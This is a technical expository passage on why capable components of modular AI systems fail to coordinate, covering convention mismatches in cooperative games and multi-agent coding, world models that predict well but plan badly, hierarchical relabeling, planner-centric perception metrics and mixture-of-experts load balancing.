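Capable components with the same goal can still fail to work together when a task has several equally good solutions and each component has learned a different one. Suppose the research assistant's writer numbers passages from 0 and its checker numbers them from 1. Either numbering would work if both used it, but with this mismatch the checker compares every citation with the wrong passage and rejects well-supported sentences. One line in a prompt would fix this coordination failure.

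The numbering is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works only if the partner makes a matching one. The coordinate system that o3 proposed in the maze experiments was also a convention. Almost any system would have worked, provided both agents used it.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to show how training creates this problem. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, they get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

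Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1.0 every time. A pair trained elsewhere also earns 1.0, but probably with a different lever. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. If each run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine levers, two such agents match one time in nine:

average cross-play score = 1/9 × 1.0 ≈ 0.11

A player paired with a stranger should pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that differs from all the others. Two players who both reason this way earn 0.9. Players trained together would never learn to choose that lever, because they can earn 1.0 by settling on one of the others.

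The general argument rests on symmetries. A symmetry is a relabeling that leaves the game's rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1.0 levers. Hu and colleagues' training method, other-play, pairs an agent with a copy of itself that sees the game under a random relabeling. An agent that always pulls the third lever then matches its copy only one time in nine. If it pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise one of the nine, its average score is

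0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

This is 0.11 when p is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when p is 1, so training now favors the lever that a stranger would also choose.

Hu and colleagues prove that if labels carry no information, an agent whose partner uses other-play can do no better than to use it too. But the designer has to supply the symmetries, which may be hard to find in a complex task. The method also gives up the extra reward that partners could earn by agreeing on a convention, and it ignores labels, which people often use to coordinate. If one of the 1.0 levers were painted red, for example, two strangers might both pull it and earn 1.0.

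The lever game is an example of zero-shot coordination, in which independently trained agents have to work together without joint practice or any agreement about what each will do. The agents' designers may still agree on a general training method, such as other-play. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins teammates of any kind and can learn about their behavior as it works with them. Adding a new model to an existing compound AI system is often closer to ad hoc teamwork, because nobody trained the older components to work with unfamiliar models.

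### Hanabi and Overcooked

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give a limited number of hints about color or number and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) defines conventions as regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. In Hanabi, for example, a hint about blue cards might by convention mean "play your newest card".

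A self-play score measures how well agents do with the partners they trained with. For two separately trained pairs, A and B, the cross-play score is

½ × (score of A's first player with B's second + score of B's first player with A's second)

The difference between average self-play and average cross-play shows how much the agents depend on private conventions. The Hanabi scores in the table come from Hu and colleagues, who trained 12 agents with each method. The "card prediction" agents also learned to predict whether each of their cards was playable. In Overcooked, two players prepare food in a shared kitchen. The Overcooked scores are averages over six kitchens in a newer version of the game, calculated from figures in Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*.

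| Game | Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hanabi | Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Hanabi | With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Hanabi | With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Hanabi | With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Overcooked | Ordinary self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Overcooked | With other-play | 142 | 15 |

In one case in Hanabi, an agent hinted a certain color to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

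Other-play helped much more in Hanabi than in Overcooked. Even in Hanabi it removed only some private codes, because it relabeled only the colors. One agent learned to use a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works however the colors are relabeled. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents scored 23.98 in self-play but only 17.36 in cross-play with three players from three separate runs.

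Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board-game club to play with two of the agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the agent trained by other-play and 9.15 with the one trained by ordinary self-play.

Newer training methods have nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi. In Chirra and colleagues' tests, a method that rewards agents for keeping their play varied during training scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 in cross-play. The same agents averaged only 4.41 with Will-Hanabi, a program that follows conventions used by human players. Agents from separate runs of one method can evidently arrive at the same conventions without becoming any easier for outsiders to work with.

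Small differences in how developers implement a method may matter less. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 implementations of other-play in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from other runs of the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different implementations. The study covers only one game and one method.

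### Whether language models already share conventions

Language models may coordinate with each other more easily than game-playing agents that learn from scratch, because language models share human language and much of their training text. When two people have to name the same number between 1 and 100 without talking, they often pick 1, 50 or 100. These options, called focal points, stand out for reasons unrelated to the reward. Models trained on similar text might also converge on the same focal points.

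In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on cultural knowledge. Telling them to choose the most culturally relevant option brought them up to the human level. Models from the same family agreed more often. Longer reasoning didn't help, and one model often argued at length and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled.

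Models can also feel sure of a convention that their partner doesn't share. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair earns 10 for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal for free with a light, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If the two meanings of the light are equally likely, signaling and guessing earns

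½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0

Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5. Both players can also end the game for a small reward.

Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, took "light on" as the natural signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it as the natural signal for a dog. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

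Some models relied on alphabetical order, but those that sorted the words paired "cat" with "off", while those that treated the light as 0 and 1 paired it with "on". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Chirra and colleagues found much better coordination with newer models in a different setup. They gave each model two hours to write a program that played the game, test it with a copy of itself and revise it. They told the model that its program should work with independently written partners. Every run started afresh with a differently worded prompt. The Overcooked scores below are again averages over six kitchens.

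| Model that wrote the programs | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 178 | 156 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Programs by different models were also compatible, especially those by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Some of the programs signaled which convention they would use, detected when a partner departed from it, and switched to another convention.

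The models probably hadn't memorized the solutions. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and the models also did well in two kitchens designed for the study. But shared training data could still have helped in a subtler way, because models that learned from much the same code and text may tend to write similar programs. The experiment can't distinguish this effect from good reasoning about unfamiliar partners.

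However, shared training data is not enough by itself. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, stronger models produced a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. They were better at finding private conventions, and also better at avoiding them when asked to. Strong components may therefore work well with unfamiliar partners if their developers make that a goal, but developers who train components separately usually don't.

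The setup also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs coordinated well in Overcooked, but when the model chose its own moves in the cat-and-dog game, it removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, even though the prompt asked for play that would suit unfamiliar partners. Testing and revising the programs seems to have been important, but the games also differ, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from it.

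Performance may drop less sharply in mixed teams of language models than in mixed teams of agents trained from scratch. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Hanabi teams that combined Grok 3 Mini with the weaker o4-mini scored between teams made up entirely of one model or the other.

### When sameness gets in the way

Similar habits help agents that need to make the same choice but get in the way when the agents need to choose differently. In experiments Anthropic published in August 2026, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". When another group was free to build anything impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

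Suppose two agents choose independently among several targets, each picking target *k* with probability pₖ. Then

chance of the same choice = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

chance of different choices = 1 − chance of the same choice

With eight targets, two agents that choose completely at random pick different targets 7/8 of the time, which helps when each target needs only one agent. When a target needs both, they pick the same one only 1/8 of the time. Always choosing the most obvious target has the opposite effect, so no fixed level of randomness suits both kinds of target.

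In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested simulated agents that collected colored balls without communicating. Some balls required exactly one agent and others required all of them. With randomness turned off, two copies of a model never finished the task when they had to divide the balls. They kept choosing the same ball, noticing the collision and switching to the same alternative. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference, because the labels did not determine which agent should take which ball.

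Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice helped only partly. The predictions were over 90% accurate when both agents needed the same ball, but only about 30% when they had to divide the balls. Yuan and colleagues then told the agents to work out from the scene whether each target needed one agent or all of them, and to use their roles to divide the work. Across the whole benchmark, the success rate rose from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6% with these instructions.

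Stronger models may manage without such instructions. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in one-round games where each model knew that its partner was a copy of itself. Several open models did well when the players gained by choosing the same action, but came close to the worst possible result when they gained by choosing different ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in both cases, possibly because they could use their positions as players 1 and 2 to decide who took which action. Only the open models were tested in larger teams, and they did much worse there.

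Agents can also agree too readily on an answer. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to the whole group pointed to the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups using other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the groups had enough information, but either the agents didn't mention what only they knew or the others gave it too little weight.

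### Code that merges but does not work

Programmers depend on conventions for names, data formats and the order of a function's inputs. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave each of two coding agents a different user's request to change the same program. The users' goals did not conflict, because one program could satisfy both requests. Some pairs of requests needed a shared interface, and others needed changes to the same lines of code. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

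| Arrangement | Shared interface | Same lines of code |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |
| Two agents, aware of each other | 60% | 26% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 63% | 20% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages and see both requests | 83% | 56% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 77% | 54% |

In 53% of the failures on shared-interface tasks, the agents' changes merged without trouble but used inconsistent names, function inputs or data formats. For example, one agent might write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. Either choice is reasonable, as with the levers.

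Missing conventions explain at most part of the loss, because the agents also couldn't see each other's requests. Letting them see both requests recovered most of the loss. Messages alone recovered little, partly because recipients never read about a third of them and read fewer than a quarter before starting to edit. The benchmark contains only tasks chosen because they require coordination, so it doesn't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary work.

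*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with older models. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. Letting the agents message each other reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise success. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use.

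On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop is compounding if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If features fail independently, a 68.6% success rate with two implies about 83% for each, so three would all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual success rates were well below these.

In Anthropic's game-building experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours. The share of proposed changes that the agents merged into the main code fell as groups grew, steeply with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also working extensively on shared files. All the groups produced poor games, including those that merged most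 of their changes.

### Agreements, roles and shared state

Developers can write conventions down instead of relying on components to learn the same ones. Chirra and colleagues gave their models a description of the Hanabi conventions followed by a program called Will-Hanabi. Claude Fable 5.1's average score with Will-Hanabi rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with a copy of itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 7.42 to 18.54. But with programs trained on records of human games, which don't follow those conventions, Fable scored slightly lower with the description (18.17) than without it (19.34).

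The researchers also trained neural networks to play well with themselves while imitating programs written with these conventions. The networks scored about 24 in both self-play and cross-play, and almost 22 with Will-Hanabi. Written conventions can therefore guide training with little loss of skill.

When nobody knows which conventions a partner uses, shared principles may be safer. Hayler and colleagues told agents to avoid any signal or role assignment that an equivalent one could replace. With this advice, the agents consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game and earned 5. In other games it made them too cautious: they kept choosing the safe option when they could have established a convention as they played.

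Assigned roles help only if they settle who does what. Anthropic tried telling its game-building agents what type of team to form, and tried appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference. Role labels alone also failed for Yuan and colleagues. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, agents that could see both requests often agreed on who would edit the disputed code. Runs with such an agreement succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others, although agents may also have found it easier to agree on easier tasks.

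A shared record of the work can replace some conventions by letting agents see what others have done. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum while they searched for security flaws, and the agents built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw. In the code that both groups searched, the agents with the forum found about as many flaws per token as agents working independently. The forum's main advantage was that the two groups found mostly different flaws.

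But shared records need rules of their own. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that agents may investigate the same lead twice or keep responding to each other's notes without making progress. Locks and version control can prevent conflicting edits, and a time limit or an agent that decides when to stop can end unproductive exchanges. The guide recommends that most developers start with one lead agent that assigns the work and combines the results. The other agents then don't need to agree among themselves, but details can get lost as they pass through the lead agent.

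Working in turns is simpler still, because the second agent can adopt the names and formats the first one chose. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, taking turns recovered most of the loss at about the same cost as working in parallel. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made them more likely to overwrite their partner's work, apparently because they mistook that work for a failed attempt at their own task. Turn-taking also becomes impractical as teams grow, since each of a hundred agents might have to wait for the other 99.

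## The same problems in other modular architectures

Coordination failures predate systems built from language models. For example, agents trained to play Hanabi and Overcooked developed private conventions. Four other modular designs each have their own well-documented failure, and their developers have had longer to look for remedies.

### World models that predict well and plan badly

An agent that uses model-based reinforcement learning has two main components, a world model and a planner. The world model predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and a possible action. The planner uses these predictions to compare sequences of actions, carries out the start of the best one, and then plans again. Developers usually train the world model on recorded transitions to give a high probability to the next state that occurred. This training does not use the planner's reward.

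There is a theoretical case for training the world model this way. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a bound on how wrong a world model can be about the total reward that a way of acting will earn:

error in predicted total reward ≤ [√2 × γR / (1 − γ)²] × √ε + a term for unfamiliar behavior

Here ε is the world model's prediction error on familiar behavior, R is the largest reward for one step, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The first term is zero for a perfect world model but grows quickly with error. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and an ε of one in a million, it is already 14, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. The bound therefore guarantees little for the imperfect models that developers have, and it doesn't show which errors matter.

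Lambert, Amos and colleagues named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and measured it on two simulated tasks. They trained 1,000 world models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. Better predictions on data from expert runs tended to go with higher reward, but there was no clear trend on data covering the whole range of possible states.

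They then took a cart-and-pole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the planner do badly without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the model's prediction score improved slightly. A small change in the model's prediction at one moment was enough to change the planner's actions. This shows that a model can have a serious fault that its prediction score doesn't reveal, though ordinary training doesn't search for such faults.

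*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) shows more directly why the score misses them. In the paper's small grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six affect the best action. The others describe distractions, such as an object that moves at random. The researchers added noise to a perfect world model, sometimes to the numbers that mattered and sometimes mostly to the distractions.

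| World model | Total prediction error | Planner's success |
|---|---:|---:|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 97% |
| Noise on the distractions | 0.151 | 97% |
| Noise mostly on what matters | 0.152 | 37% |

Across 55 world models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25. When Wang and colleagues counted only errors in the six relevant numbers, it was −0.84. The experiment makes this contrast as sharp as possible because the planner uses only those six numbers. Real tasks also don't come with a list of what is relevant, and the researchers report a negative result from trying to estimate relevance from a learned model.

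The mismatch also affects newer world models that predict a network's internal vectors instead of images. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, gave one such model five more rounds of training on a block-pushing task. The first round cut its prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four cut the error by a further 11%, but success stayed between 93.6% and 94.7%. Across the 15 checkpoints (five rounds in each of three training runs), error and success had a correlation of −0.01.

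A small benefit could have gone undetected, since Cheung and He say that their tests can't detect differences below about four to seven points. But the task wasn't too easy to show improvement, because with sparse training data, success rose from 80.0% to 89.2% after the first round and ended at 87.5%. In a different task, moving between two rooms, extra training cut the error by 93% with no detectable gain in planning.

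Choosing a world model by its prediction error can lead to worse planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model on the two-room task and finds that the most accurate version was the worst for planning over long distances. The versions also received different amounts of history, which could explain the result instead.

Developers now use video generators as world models too, and often judge them by how realistic the video looks. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) calls this a new form of the same objective mismatch. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested such generators by using them to help an agent act. When the task was to identify partly hidden objects, a vision-language model working alone succeeded 50.3% of the time. It succeeded 57.7% of the time with predicted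 video from either SVD, a generator with 1.5 billion parameters, or Hunyuan, which has 13 billion. Across their tasks, training a generator on examples of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better generator.

### Training the world model for its planner

Lambert and colleagues tried to remedy this by giving more weight to training examples close to the path an expert would take. An example at distance d from that path gets a weight proportional to e^(−d). This helped the agent learn from small datasets, but results became more variable with large ones. Performance also fell when the examples were too close to the path, because the model then couldn't handle small deviations. And the method requires knowing the best path in advance, which is what the planner is supposed to find.

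A more general remedy trains the world model to get values right. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, and planners commonly judge an action by

reward now + γ × value of the next state

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if they give the same results in this calculation for a chosen set of policies (ways of acting) and value functions. A model that puts the wandering object in the wrong place is then as good as a perfect one, so a small network can use its capacity for the key and the door. The paper argues that this principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a game-playing system whose world model learns to predict what its planner needs.

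Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that such training objectives, including MuZero's, don't always lead to the right model and values when used in the usual way. They propose corrections.

Fitting a component more closely to one planner and one task can also reduce modularity by making the component harder to reuse. In a second version of Wang and colleagues' grid world, a color that had been irrelevant determined which of two goals was safe, so world models that had been equally good for the first task were not equally good for the second. Training a world model only to be useful for the first task would not have rewarded learning the color, whereas a model trained to predict everything might have served both tasks.

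Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and identified three other kinds of remedy. One corrects for training data that came from an outdated policy or an imperfect model, another derives both components' objectives from a single probability problem, and the third sends gradients through the planner into the world model.

### Managers that learn from outdated workers

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a manager sets short-term goals and a worker tries to reach them. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes one such system, HIRO, which controls a simulated four-legged "ant". At fixed intervals, the manager sets a target change in the position of the ant's body and limbs. The worker moves the joints and gets more reward the closer the ant comes to the target position. The manager's reward comes from the task itself, such as getting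 through a maze.

Both components learn at the same time, largely from stored records of earlier attempts. Reusing records greatly reduces the practice they need, but it misleads the manager as the worker improves. Suppose the manager once set a goal of moving five meters, and the poorly trained worker moved the ant only two. From that record, the manager would learn that a five-meter goal moves the ant two meters, although the improved worker would now move it much further.

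Nachum and colleagues' solution is goal relabeling. Instead of discarding the old record, HIRO looks for a goal that would make the current worker behave as the old one did. For each candidate goal g, it calculates

score of g = −½ × sum of (recorded action − current worker's action under g)²

over the steps in the record, and it replaces the old goal with the candidate that scores highest. In the example, the best match is probably a goal of about two meters. The corrected record then shows that asking for two meters moves the ant two meters, which is roughly true of the current worker.

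HIRO tries ten candidate goals: the original goal, the change in position that actually occurred, and eight random ones near that change. If none of them would make the current worker repeat the old actions, the corrected record is still misleading.

HIRO reached the end of a maze in 99% of tests. It succeeded in 92% of tests when the ant had to push a block out of its way, and in 66% when the ant had to push a block into a gap and cross over it. A single policy without a manager made almost no progress on these tasks.

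Nachum and colleagues also tested HIRO without relabeling. It did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on the two with blocks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compares several kinds of relabeling in a U-shaped maze. All of them sped up learning, and HIRO's did better than hindsight relabeling, which treats the place the ant reached as the goal.

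In another variant, the worker stayed fixed while the manager learned. The researchers trained the worker alone for two million steps on random goals, froze it, and then trained the manager. This is close to how developers build a compound AI system around a finished language model. This variant beat HIRO on a simple task in which the ant gathers apples and avoids bombs, but it did worse on the harder navigation tasks. Those tasks need different movements at different stages, and random practice evidently didn't prepare the worker for all of them.

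The choice of interface mattered even more. When the manager expressed goals as learned vectors instead of actual positions, the ant never completed any of the three navigation tasks. Nachum and colleagues attribute this to positions having a fixed meaning, which lets the worker start learning to reach them before the manager has learned anything useful.

A developer who trains a planner on old logs faces the same problem whenever somebody upgrades the executor. Li and colleagues avoided it in AgentFlow by keeping the executor frozen and training the planner on fresh runs. The developer could in principle relabel the old instructions, but would need to know how likely the new executor is to repeat the logged actions, and providers of closed models may not reveal those probabilities.

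### Perception scores that ignore the driver's needs

In a traditional self-driving system, a perception component finds cars, pedestrians and other objects, a forecaster predicts where they will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller steers and brakes. Wei and colleagues note that developers typically build the forecaster independently of the controller, so components that pass their own tests may still fail when combined.

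Standard tests of perception count missed and falsely detected objects. They penalize missing a distant parked car about as much as missing a car braking directly ahead. Wu and colleagues' stereo-vision study found a related problem, in which better average measurements made distant cars harder to detect.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, instead measure how much a mistake would change the car's path. They trained a neural planner on recorded drives to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given the objects around it. To test a detector, they run the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. If p is the probability of each position given the true objects, and q is the probability given the detected ones, the penalty at each moment is

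sum over positions of p × log(p / q)

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions agree. Suppose that with the true objects, the planner gives a 90% probability to braking and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses a parked car far away, the probabilities stay the same and the penalty is 0. If it misses the car ahead and the probabilities become 20% and 80%, the penalty is

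0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.8) ≈ 1.15

The resulting penalty was larger for missing nearby and fast-moving vehicles, even though nobody told the planner which objects were important. Philion and colleagues also showed people scenes in which their metric and the standard ones ranked the severity of mistakes differently. People agreed with the new metric 79% of the time. This is good evidence that the metric matches human judgment, but not that detectors chosen with it would cause fewer crashes.

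The metric also inherits its planner's weaknesses. If the planner had learned to ignore cyclists, the metric would not penalize a detector for missing one. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another metric of this type, warns that scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner. A company that changes its planner may therefore have to test its detectors again.

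### The move to end-to-end driving

Training all the components on driving removes the need to guess what the planner requires from perception. In an end-to-end system, gradients from the final driving decision flow back to the layers that process camera images. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that a foundation model trained this way now controls the vehicles in Waymo's commercial fleet, and that Tesla uses one too.

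A system trained end to end can still have visible internal structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes components that exchange vectors and learn together through gradients. The system also produces compact descriptions of objects and the road, which other software can use to check its decisions, run simulations and score its driving. Designers therefore largely avoid having to choose between informative vectors and readable messages, but the system has to produce both. The readable description is only useful as a check if it matches what the vectors lead the car to do.

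Waymo (2026) favors fewer models but argues against a pure end-to-end network, because engineers can't easily tell how it makes decisions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, adds that even the best models hallucinate and that a car can't undo its mistakes. Waymo isn't neutral, since some of its competitors rely on such networks. Crash rates alone wouldn't settle the argument, because companies also differ in their sensors, maps and choice of roads.

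At an autonomous driving industry summit in September 2026, NVIDIA described a design in which a classical system and a reasoning model each propose a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and picks one (Nikkei Business, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, 2026). This can catch mistakes that only one of the systems makes, but the arbitration layer has to identify the better path, much as a checker has to identify a correct answer.

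### Robots that need to retrain their eyes

Robot developers often start with a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further to output movements. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how well such models suit controlling robots. They added a small network that turns the model's output into actions, which increased the number of parameters by less than 1%, and trained the combined model on recorded robot movements. They compared training everything with freezing either the vision encoder or the word embeddings (the vectors that represent words). The table shows the success rate on four simulated tasks, such as picking up a carrot.

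| Starting model | Everything trained | Vision encoder frozen | Word embeddings frozen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.0 | 24.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8 | 25.5 | 49.0 |
| PaliGemma 1 | 55.3 | 13.3 | 52.3 |

Freezing the vision encoder lowered performance by between 21 and 42 points, while freezing the word embeddings made little difference. The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain this. With its encoder frozen, the larger Qwen model still had 7.6 billion parameters to train, twice as many as the smaller model has in total. It still did much worse than the smaller model trained in full.

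One possible reason is that the encoder had learned from photographs and had trouble with simulated images. To test this, Zhang and colleagues added a training stage in which another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, learned to predict robot actions from real photographs. They then froze its encoder and trained the model as a robot controller. The controller scored 27.6% without the added stage, 28.0% when the encoder was also frozen during that stage, and 45.7% when the encoder was free to learn during it. The encoder therefore needed to learn what matters for movement, not just what simulated objects look like.

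The same model scored 56.3% when everything could learn during controller training, so that stage recovered about 63% of the loss from freezing. The extra stage used the same collection of robot recordings as the controller's training, so the result doesn't show that a general-purpose encoder could serve any robot. Each score comes from 96 simulated attempts, and the researchers report the best checkpoint. Differences of one or two points therefore mean little, but the effect of freezing the encoder is far larger.

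Better scores on visual questions did not reliably produce better controllers either. The two were correlated on only one of three sets of robot tasks. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, scored highest on the carrot-picking set, at 60.4%. Extra training made Qwen models better at skills that seem useful to a robot, such as pointing at a location or judging distances, but the controllers built from them did no better than before, and most did slightly worse.

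The frozen encoder's fault could be a coordination failure or a capability gap, depending on what the encoder's job is. It was good at helping a language model answer questions, and tuning it to work with a new component recovered much of the loss. But it also seems to have lacked visual detail needed for movement.

### Experts that do not specialize

In modular networks, gradients cross every interface, and the components can still divide the work badly. A mixture of experts contains several smaller networks, the experts, and a router that decides how much each one contributes. If expert *m* produces yₘ and the router gives it weight pₘ, the output is

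y = p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + … + p_M y_M

Many large language models use a sparse version of this design, in which the router sends each token to only a few experts in each layer. This lets the model have many parameters without using them all for every token. Developers train the experts and the router together to improve the model's final output.

Ideally each expert would specialize, but an expert that happens to do slightly better at the start may receive more examples, so it improves faster and receives even more. In the extreme case, called collapse, some experts process nearly all the examples and others process none.

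Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 models on artificial problems where they knew the ideal division of labor. In one kind of problem, the input contained two numbers and a label that indicated which rule to use to combine them. There were between 2 and 32 rules, and the modular networks had one expert for each rule, so perfect specialization was possible.

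The researchers compared a single network, an ordinary modular network, a modular network whose router saw only the rule label, and one in which they assigned each rule to its own expert by hand. The hand-assigned version performed best most often, especially with many rules. The ordinary modular network usually performed only slightly better than the single network. Its experts specialized poorly, and both this problem and collapse got worse as the number of rules grew. Showing the router only the label helped a little.

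One of their measures of collapse, for R experts and R equally common rules, is

1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used expert)

The measure is 0 when all the experts do equal shares of the work and 1 when one of them does nothing. With four experts that do 30%, 30%, 30% and 10% of the work, it is 1 − 4 × 0.10 = 0.6.

These were small networks on artificial problems, and developers of real systems don't know how many rules their data contain. But the experiment shows that joint training can fail to find a good arrangement even when the components can learn it.

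### Balancing the load

Mittal and colleagues suggest load balancing as a possible remedy. A widely used form, introduced with Google's Switch Transformer in 2021, adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert *i*, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α sets the penalty's strength. With four experts and equal shares, the penalty is α × 4 × (4 × 0.25²) = α. If one expert gets 70% and the others get 10% each, the penalty rises to α × 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08α. Training therefore pushes the router towards equal shares.

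This penalty gives the router a second objective, which can conflict with sending each token to the expert best suited to it. A strong penalty can make the model worse, and a weak one may not prevent collapse. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, mainly relied on a different method. Each expert has a bias that is added to its score when the router chooses experts, but not when the model combines their outputs. After each training step, the method slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. If expert A scores 0.50 for a token and expert B scores 0.45, the router normally picks A. If A's bias falls to −0.10 while B's stays at zero, the router picks B.

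Both methods even out the work, but experts can share work equally without specializing. In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, a router that chose at random produced neither collapse nor specialization. Load balancing still keeps a large share of the parameters from going to waste and spreads the computation more evenly across the chips that hold the experts.

### How the designs differ

Not all of the remedies carry over to compound language-model systems, because the designs differ in what components can do and what can pass between them. "Adapts at run time" in the table means a component can change how it works with another component without further training.

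| Design | Do gradients cross the interface? | Adapts at run time? | General-purpose components? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound language-model system | Rarely, because text and tools block them | Yes, through instructions, questions and feedback | Language models are, but retrievers and tools are narrower |
| World model and planner | Usually not, except with differentiable planning | The planner replans, but usually can't correct the model | Usually limited to one environment |
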